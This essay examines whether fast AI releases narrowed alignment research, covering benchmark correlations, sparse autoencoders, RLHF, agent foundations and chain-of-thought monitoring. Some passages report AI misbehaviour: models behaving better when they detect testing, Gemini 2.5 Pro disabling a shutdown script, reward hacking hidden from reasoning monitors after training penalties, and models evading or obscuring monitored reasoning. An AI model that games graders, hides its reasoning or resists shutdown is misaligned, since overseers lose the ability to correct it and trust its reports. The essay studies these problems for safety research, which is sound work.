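Several more recent tests of behaviour show only a weak link with capability. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined AI agents are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, the correlation with capability was about 0.10. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how 15 models, including some of this year's, handle human rights in everyday situations. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score but hardly did better on avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which was 1.06 points behind on capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly worse on avoiding harm.

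These results match those of Ren and colleagues, who also found low or negative correlations for most tests of behaviour and high ones for tests of knowledge. None of the newer studies reran the full 2024 set on current models, so the original figures may be out of date.

Weak models can distort such tests by failing to act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone. General ability correlated at 0.91 with whether a model took any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with whether the action was safe. A test that counts inaction as safety would therefore make the least capable models look careful.

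*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor to the 2024 paper, tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. It found that a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the same answers are scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models, so results from a small sample can be misleading.

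A program that labels every record "unsafe" gets 0.69 on R-Judge's official score, which is higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. If researchers had competed on this score alone, they could have raised it by making their models label more records "unsafe".

### Many tests of a few known risks

A field can have many benchmarks that all measure much the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from educational testing to compare eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. The method estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models, then infers each model's underlying ability.

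Three factors explained 77 per cent of the differences between models: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Two of the refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated strongly and negatively with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous, so a developer could raise the first two scores partly by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, so no single score can represent all three factors.

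Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also showed that about ten well-chosen questions can replace several of the full tests, at 1 to 3 per cent of the cost. This would help evaluators keep up with new models, but it would also increase the speed advantage of approaches with a score over those without one.

Safety benchmarks mostly cover familiar risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81 per cent) tested only risks that their designers had defined in advance. Another 33 looked for new examples of risks that researchers already partly understood, and only two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. In 79 per cent of the benchmarks, the main or only result was the share of answers that passed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

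A pass rate suits a product that can tolerate occasional mistakes, but much alignment research concerns rare failures that could be catastrophic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines how often alignment papers report worst-case or adversarial results. It is a pilot study of only ten papers, all coded by Navaie alone. The three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness reported such results, while the four on RLHF and the two on interpretability did not. Results also differed by sub-community in a separate audit of eight papers.

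If the type of research made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance only once in 210 times. But red-teaming papers are about attacks, so they could hardly avoid reporting adversarial results. The absence of worst-case results from the other six papers is more informative, but six papers are too few to show what is normal in two large areas. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder. For now, the pilot is a reason to suspect that researchers who develop alignment methods leave worst-case testing to others.

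### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks can also bring new people and ideas into a field. Koch and colleagues say they lower the cost of entry, because a wealthy institution can pay for a dataset once and everyone else can use it. A newcomer may struggle to get an unfamiliar theory read, but anyone can check a claim to have broken a well-known defence. *Safety, or Just Capability?* has five authors, all independent researchers, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* has two independent researchers as its lead authors.

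Outsiders may find it harder to influence what the field measures. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compared 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on related topics. It found that researchers were more likely to adopt a benchmark if its authors were prominent and its code ran, but code quality made no clear difference.

A shared test can also help an unfashionable method gain acceptance. DARPA's first speech-recognition contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program based on hand-written rules, the dominant approach to AI. The company BBN entered a statistical model of a kind that theory-minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part. Years of argument had not settled which approach was better, but these results opened the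 way for the many statistical methods of the 1990s. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that benchmarks worked even though there was reason to expect they wouldn't.

A new safety test can open up a topic, as recent work on AI agents shows. Before R-Judge appeared in 2024, researchers who wanted to know whether a model could recognise dangerous behaviour by an agent had no obvious task to start from. R-Judge gave them labelled records and a score. In 2025 this led another group to produce AgentAuditor, a method for making such judgements more accurate, and ASSEBench, a further benchmark to evaluate them. In 2026 Wang and colleagues found the flaw in R-Judge's official score and recommended that developers report what a score measures and how they calculated it.

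R-Judge was one of several agent-safety benchmarks published in 2024. Others tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks or obey instructions an attacker had hidden in material they read. By 2026 Li and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, had catalogued 40 benchmarks of agents' safety behaviour. Companies were developing agents in the same years, so some of this research would probably have happened without these benchmarks. But the benchmarks let small groups join in without building an agent or collecting their own data.

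The new benchmarks seem to have widened what researchers measure. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.22 between their agent-safety scores, compared with 0.89 between the two refusal tests. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was the safest of 18 models when safety meant refusing or failing to complete harmful tasks, but in R-Judge it labelled 96 per cent of the safe records as unsafe. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each model took each test only once. All these benchmarks require a working language model, so they add variety within prosaic alignment but give agent foundations researchers no new way to show progress.

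## How four research directions rose, faded or changed

Papers, headcounts and benchmark scores can show that an approach grew or shrank, but they seldom show why. Dated histories are better evidence of the cause, because a cause has to come before its effect. If fast releases were responsible, researchers should have changed course when releases sped up and cited deadlines, outdated models or a lack of time as reasons. Four approaches have turning points clear enough for a rough test.

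| Approach | Turning point | Models at the time | Money | Research results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2023: papers rise sixfold | ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) | Grant to OpenAI in 2017, then company budgets | People prefer models trained on feedback |
| Agent foundations | 2024: MIRI gives up technical research | GPT-4 and its first rivals | MIRI moves its budget to policy and communication | MIRI calls its main research push a failure in 2020 |
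| Sparse autoencoders | March 2025: Google DeepMind steps back | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same week | Goodfire raises $50 million a month later | Simpler tools do better in tests |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 2025: leading companies take it up | OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) | Company and government budgets | Models describe their own misbehaviour |

### RLHF: from safety project to standard practice

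In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one about 900 times, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned those choices into rewards for the robot, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. The researchers were motivated partly by safety. People can recognise many things they can't specify, and an AI that pursues a badly specified goal may do harm.

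Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for general support in the same year, but RLHF remained a small research topic until it improved a product. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, came out that November.

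The LessWrong dataset includes yearly keyword counts of arXiv papers. The searches overlap, so the rows below are not shares of a whole.

| Search | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and related methods | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Mechanistic interpretability, including sparse autoencoders | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| AI safety as a whole | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

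The number of RLHF papers grew by a factor of 71 in four years, compared with 11 for safety papers as a whole. Growth was steepest in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when the count rose more than sixfold. In 2025 the count grew by a factor of only 1.8, even though the large companies released models more often than in 2023. Growth from a base of 43 papers is bound to look fast, and the absolute increase was about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Still, ChatGPT's success explains this pattern better than the pace of later model releases.

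Cheaper methods also contributed to the growth. In May 2023 researchers introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices without a second network to predict those choices. Universities could now run preference-training experiments on open models with modest budgets. The dataset's search terms include "DPO" and "preference optimisation", so some of the growth comes from methods that did not exist in 2021.

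The dataset's compiler describes RLHF as "absorbed", meaning that it disappeared from conversations about safety because it had become the normal way to finish training a chatbot. Absorption need not narrow alignment research, because when product engineers take over a method, safety researchers can move on to problems it does not solve. This is partly what happened with RLHF. It relies on people to judge answers, and this limitation was a main motive for scalable oversight, including the Superalignment team that Leike later led. Alignment training makes up only 18 per cent of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's conference data, so RLHF has not displaced all other work in the narrower field.

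However, the large developers all finish the models they deploy by optimising the models' output in this general way. Arb Research says this makes sense only under a long list of assumptions, including that the model has learned roughly human concepts and that training in what people want will also remove what they do not want. If one of these assumptions is false, it is likely to be false for every company. The developers therefore risk correlated failure even if researchers are studying twenty other approaches, because those approaches protect nobody until a developer uses them.

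Absorption could also have left nobody responsible for finding RLHF's faults. But some researchers still look for them, though they are few compared with those who refine the method. Among 2025 papers, Arb Research lists one on models that learn to manipulate users when trained on user feedback, and another that tries to reduce misalignment by asking people to judge an answer after seeing its consequences.

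Rapid iteration probably helped RLHF stay prominent, since a company can apply the same procedure to each new model in weeks. But RLHF's main attraction was that people preferred a small model trained with it to a model a hundred times its size, and that did not depend on the release schedule.

### Agent foundations and the turn from theory

In the field's early years, most researchers had nothing to experiment on. In 2013 MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics, aiming to understand ideal reasoning before anyone built a powerful reasoner. One of its best-known results, logical induction (2016), describes how a computer could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved.

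Christiano proposed prosaic alignment as an alternative in 2016. He argued that people might build human-level AI by scaling up existing methods, without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. The argument was speculative at the time, but it became much more persuasive in 2020, when GPT-3 learned to do tasks from a few examples mainly because it was larger than its predecessors.

In the LessWrong dataset, "foundations and strategy", a family that includes agent foundations, accounted for six recorded events in 2005–2013 and about five in 2024–2026. Its share fell from 67 per cent to 6 per cent because the total rose from nine events to 82. As with conference papers, theory stayed roughly level while experimental work grew.

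MIRI itself did shrink. In late 2020 it announced that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to continue. Fast product releases did not cause the failure, since ChatGPT was still two years away and OpenAI had released one large language model that year.

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication first. Its leaders thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and they hoped for an international agreement to halt the development of more capable systems. That June, the agent foundations team left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that AI had advanced rapidly and that its leaders had become more pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough.

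MIRI doubted that theory could arrive in time because AI was advancing quickly. If OpenAI had built GPT-4 in secret and sold nothing, anyone who knew about it would have had the same reason for doubt. Releases may have mattered indirectly, because successful products attracted the investment that paid for faster progress. Slower releases would therefore have kept MIRI's theorists in place only if they had also slowed AI progress.

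A loss of funding is a less convincing explanation. The dataset's compiler suggests that abstract theory stopped persuading donors once language models dominated the field, but the compiler's own comparison puts agent foundations among the areas where grants outpaced publications. Although that comparison is unreliable, as its error on interpretability shows, it does not support the idea that theorists ran out of money first. MIRI had a budget of about $7.5 million a year and chose to spend it on something else.

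Small groups and individuals now carry on this and related theoretical work. They include Dovetail, the Alignment Research Center, the few people working on the learning-theoretic agenda and Google DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, is developing a theory of agents as coalitions of smaller agents. No headcount for 2026 shows whether these efforts together have replaced what MIRI lost.

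Ngo has also argued that the retreat from theory went too far. He was commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained a change of direction. He thinks much of the field now produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, and much of the rest is engineering that might reduce risk without anyone understanding why. He wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he regards agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as nearly the only robustly beneficial areas.

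Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disagreed, saying that most progress in the world comes from incremental work. He said methods such as AI control and scalable oversight could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could prove in advance that they would work. Who is right depends on how difficult alignment is. The move away from theory was sensible if partial measures reliably reduce the risk, but if they fail together against a sufficiently capable system, most of the field is working on the wrong approaches. Neither position follows from how often companies release models.

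Ngo tentatively offers a cultural explanation for the shift. He suspects that effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to compare the expected impact of different projects, taught a generation of researchers to prefer work with a clear path to results. He points out that Newton and Darwin could not have described such a path before they had their theories. Ngo says the full story is probably more complicated, but the pressure he describes towards short projects would exist under any release schedule.

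### Sparse autoencoders: a popular tool meets its tests

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers at every layer. Single numbers in the list rarely mean much, because the network seems to store more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to rewrite the list as a small selection from a much larger menu of features. In simplified form:

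f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here x is the original list, f gives the strength of every feature on the menu, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from those features. The function σ sets weak values to zero. W, V, b and c are numbers that the SAE learns by minimising:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds a penalty, λ, for each feature in use. There may be anywhere from 16,000 to a million features, but the penalty keeps all but perhaps ten to 150 of them at zero for a given token. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents.

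Anthropic and an independent group both published promising results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023. In May 2024 Anthropic showed that SAEs worked on one of its commercial models, where they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning that feature up made the model mention the bridge in almost every answer. Two months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of SAEs.

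Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check an SAE against, so researchers competed to rebuild the original numbers more accurately and with fewer features, the two quantities in the formula. Google DeepMind's team later judged this a serious mistake. It had spent much of 2024 improving those scores, which were in effect the wrong benchmark, without knowing what level of error would make an SAE useful. It felt it had learned little in the first six months.

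### The tests behind Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's test of SAEs on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help to do harm. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up the model's internal numbers using learned weights. A probe needs much less compute than an SAE but is harder to interpret. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful SAE features to ignore irrelevant details and so handle unfamiliar prompts better.

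The study used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for the hardest test. The test prompts came from different collections and included jailbreaks absent from training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request followed by an instruction to repeat it in capital letters.

The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means that a detector ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A detector using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

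Another experiment suggested why. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original numbers, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the improved SAEs. The reconstruction had evidently lost some of the information that mattered most for unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. All the questions were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team fixed this before the comparison, which probably also improved the result of the linear probe that beat the SAEs, so SAEs deserve some credit for that result.

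Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested a much wider range of tasks, using 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to basketball players. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on a validation set and then measured it on fresh examples. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. Including them brought no meaningful average gain when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, and the ordinary method did better in a direct comparison on wrongly labelled data.

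*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a follow-up post, reports that promising results for SAEs vanished whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong simple alternative. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But other groups had reported similar failures when they used SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge or steer a model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues said their own results would not have been enough to change course.

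The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It moved to other subjects, including the differences between versions of a model, model organisms of deception, and models that reason in writing. Research results are by far the best explanation for the March decision. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same week, but the experiments used an older and smaller model, and the team's reasons would have held without a launch. A lack of funding doesn't explain the decision either, since Goodfire raised $50 million for interpretability the following month.

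### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

New models had more influence on what the team did next. In the December post, Google DeepMind gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and proposed to work on concrete safety problems instead, starting with the simplest methods. Its main reasons were that ambitious work had progressed less than hoped and that models had changed. They now used tools, wrote long chains of reasoning and sometimes recognised when they were being tested, and most existing interpretability techniques worked poorly on such behaviour.

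The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, largely because the model could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that awareness from its internal activity, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They had found the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind says that researchers had barely observed this kind of test awareness before 2025, so nobody could have done the project on older models.

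The post also recommends giving an open-ended idea about two weeks to show promise, and paying attention to new model behaviour because the first people to study it will make the easiest discoveries. Both habits suit a fast release schedule, and this advice is the closest evidence in the four histories that researchers adapt their choice of problem to the pace of releases. A project that needs two years to produce its first useful result would be hard to pursue under the two-week rule, although the team accepts longer periods for some kinds of work and lets researchers extend a project that is going well.

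But the team denies that it made the change to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to choose its work. It would want quick feedback even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress usually comes through shorter steps. It concedes that curiosity-driven science may produce the largest breakthroughs, and that its own members disagree about how much of it to support. But it thinks interpretability already has too many people following their curiosity and too few testing whether their insights are useful, so the next researcher would be more useful in the second group.

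### Those who kept going

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the March experiments had tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an SAE that separated every concept perfectly might not make a better detector of harmful prompts. In his view, the experiments tested whether a detector handles new prompts better when it relies on only a few concepts, which is not a question about SAEs. If an ordinary classifier does better, he argued, the task did not need interpretability, and that should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole, not just for SAEs. Marks would rather test cases where suitable data are unavailable. For example, a person might read a classifier's features and delete those about gender, without having examples that separate gender from the trait the classifier is meant to detect.

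Nanda replied that many failures together had changed his mind, and that good uses of a really powerful tool should not be so hard to find. Marks partly agreed. He had always treated SAEs as a rough way of grouping a model's activity, but he said that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's thoughts had good reason to be disappointed.

Others defended the original ambition with different tools. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most connections are fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few links for a person to follow. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal reply to the pragmatic turn, an OpenAI researcher compares the result with a well-known circuit analysis from 2022. The older circuit needed more than two dozen attention heads (components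 that move information between words), each with 64 channels, while the new models handle tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

The reply argues that a safety method is more likely to survive a change in AI design if people know why it works. It also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero under the strictest measures its author can think of. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because OpenAI built simple models from scratch, while the 2022 researchers had to explain a model that already existed. One commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were now pursuing different approaches, which is the opposite of narrowing.

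Researchers continued to use SAEs. The number of mechanistic interpretability papers more than doubled in 2025, though work on many of them must have begun before March. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released SAEs for every layer of ten models, but confirmed in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that fundamental SAE research remained a low priority. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they released the SAEs because of a surge of work using them.

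Later evidence has mostly supported the sceptics. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. Artificial data may not resemble a real language model, but the test avoids Marks's objection because it checks directly whether an SAE finds the right features.

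Effort therefore concentrated on SAEs in 2024 and spread out in 2025. *Pragmatic interpretability*, an entry in Arb Research's survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work in the pragmatic style, which is a sizeable group but far from a dominant one.

### Monitoring written reasoning: an approach that new models opened

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and developers train them to do this well by rewarding correct results. Earlier chatbots could explain their steps on request, but reasoning models need the chain of thought to solve hard problems, so monitoring it is much more useful.

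Research followed within months. In early 2025 OpenAI published a study on catching misbehaviour this way, and in July researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly urged developers to keep models' reasoning open to such monitoring. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used it to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They did all this by reading the text and changing the prompt, without needing to examine the network's internals.

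This history suggests that new models can widen research as well as narrow it. A company changed how its models worked to make them more capable, and as a side effect made a new approach to safety possible. No funder or theorist had created that opportunity. More releases gave researchers more models to compare, and under a slower schedule they would presumably have started later.

The approach has an obvious weakness, which Google measured by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them at length.

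| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of hacks, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about 10 per cent. On that assumption, most of the drop in hacking-related words must have come from the model saying less about the hacks it did mention.

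In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. The evidence comes from one small run, which was not part of any production model, and a single comparison. But it is consistent with a warning in OpenAI's 2025 study that training against suspicious thoughts may teach a model to hide them, and Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write while reasoning.

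Later models may be removing the opportunity that o1 created. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers say GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist and others had asked developers to report such changes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. However, a 2025 Google DeepMind study found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks too hard to solve without written reasoning. This protection may shrink because more capable models will need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

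At least one model has already been released before researchers could test it for a skill relevant to safety. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model mislead a monitor. Nobody knew this at launch because the benchmark that measures the skill did not exist yet. A longer gap between training and release might have given researchers time to develop the benchmark, but they would still have needed to think of it.

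Companies could also build models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would leave a monitor nothing to read. Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but has found the problem hard to study productively because it does not know what the models will look like. In cases like this, the team usually prefers to wait for better examples. Waiting avoids work on the wrong design, but if a company makes the change quickly, researchers will start looking for a new monitoring method only after the current one has stopped working.

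## Evidence from other sciences on speed, competition and concentration

Four histories are too few to separate the effect of release schedules from those of money, research results and the arrival of language models. Studies of other sciences have much larger samples, and some have a comparison group, such as scientists who have little reason to race or whose funders give them longer to succeed. But none of these studies concerns alignment research, and few directly measure the range of approaches in a field.

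### AI research before and after ChatGPT

AI research as a whole is the nearest comparison. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) examined the AI papers posted to arXiv by August 2020. They used a statistical model to group words that tend to occur together into about 550 topics, then estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic.

One of their measures of diversity uses the sum of squared shares, which also appears in the formula for the effective number of approaches. Another, the Rao–Stirling index, takes account of how different the topics are:

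D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here each p is a topic's share of the research, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. D is the average distance between two pieces of research picked at random. If distances run from 0 to 1, three topics with equal shares, all at distance 1 from each other, give a D of 0.67. If those distances are only 0.2, D falls to 0.13.

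Both measures show diversity rising strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread, and levelling off from 2017. A third measure, which ignores the size of each topic, shows a somewhat different pattern. The main pattern held when Klinger and colleagues changed the topic model, the definition of an AI paper and the number of papers per year. They call their results broadly consistent with narrowing, but they mainly found that diversity stopped growing. They also accept that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. The plateau began about five years before ChatGPT, so rapid chatbot releases can't have started it.

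Their comparison of companies with other institutions is more relevant to the role of product development. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, papers with a company author covered a narrower range than the rest by every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning, and did less on health, ethics and older AI methods.

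The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how much each had published. Companies were narrower on the two main measures, but only three of the twelve estimates differ clearly from zero. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Product launches don't directly explain why a university would be narrow, although these universities are the companies' most frequent co-authors.

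Individual organisations seem to have broadened slightly over those years, although the field as a whole did not. This can happen if they all add the same topics. The same may have happened at AI companies when they widened their safety research after mid-2024, with each company covering more topics but becoming more similar to the others.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They found that some topics stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from under 4 per cent in 2022 to 19 per cent in 2025. Over the same three years, the share for diffusion models, which generate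 images by gradually removing noise, rose from 1.5 to 11 per cent. The number of reinforcement learning papers grew ninefold between 2017 and 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so their share stayed at about 6 per cent.

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is consolidating around fewer themes, though they don't calculate an overall index of diversity. Their best evidence comes from ACL, a conference on language processing, where the number of papers on several older tasks stopped growing or fell. At NeurIPS, the largest conference, established subjects still had many papers, but their share of the total fell. New specialities also appeared within the dominant topics. For instance, the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from 13 in 2023 to 100 in 2025.

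Two papers about language models can study the same chatbot and share no method or theory. The surge in such papers is therefore stronger evidence that researchers converged on one kind of system, which is the assumption behind prosaic alignment, than that they converged on one way of studying it. As with RLHF, the timing fits a response to ChatGPT's success better than a response to the pace of later releases, but Khanbayov and Kurban did not test any cause.

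### What happens when scientists use AI as a tool

AI is also changing how scientists work, and may suit some problems better than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, and it found about 311,000 (0.75 per cent). Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

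Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Some of this gap may come from existing differences between scientists who take up AI and those who do not, although AI users still had an advantage over non-users with similar early careers.

As a group, however, the AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured, roughly, the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covers. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of their subfields.

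Hao and colleagues describe this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than the other 99 per cent of papers without narrowing the range those papers cover. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI papers replaced more varied work. Part of the difference might come from shared vocabulary, since people who use neural networks describe their methods in similar words.

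The study suggests that the availability of data may be the cause. AI papers were concentrated in subjects with plenty of data, while a subject's earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much its researchers used AI. Alignment research has a similar imbalance in data. Each new chatbot gives researchers another system to attack and more answers to score and classify, but nobody has data on systems far more capable than people. AI tools could therefore draw researchers towards tests of current models even if companies released those models slowly.

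The effect could differ for newer tools. Most of the AI methods in the study find patterns in data, and Hao and colleagues call their results for generative AI preliminary. A system that proves theorems might instead make mathematical approaches such as agent foundations easier to pursue.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper engaged with one another 22 per cent less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They suspect this leads to more overlapping work, because people who don't read each other can unknowingly study nearly the same thing. This reportedly happened to some newcomers to interpretability.

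AI could also narrow research at an earlier stage, if many people ask the same few chatbots what to study and get similar suggestions. Hao and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they identified AI use from titles and abstracts, which seldom reveal where an idea came from.

### Racing to publish first

The effect of competition on the quality of research is easier to measure than its effect on the range of approaches. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Teams deposit their structures in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which holds dates for each project and objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data.

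Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by using facts available before the work began to predict how often other scientists would cite it. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points (60 per cent) more likely to involve a race between teams than those at the 10th. Researchers finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

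To test whether difficulty explained the result, since important proteins might be harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups. The US government pays these groups to solve a wide variety of structures, and they care less about publishing first. Only about a fifth of their structures ever appear in journals. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should fall as steeply with potential in these groups as elsewhere. It fell less steeply, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible.

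They also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers expected. Those who expected more competition planned to work faster and do fewer checks. The results were similar in most of the other sciences surveyed, from ecology to social psychology. However, only about 8 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey, and answers about a planned project may not match behaviour in a real one.

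Quality in this study means how well scientists carried out the work, which is separate from the range of approaches they tried. The study shows that promising structures attract more teams, but not that other proteins go unstudied as a result. It is therefore relevant to whether speed harms alignment research, but provides little evidence on whether speed has narrowed it.

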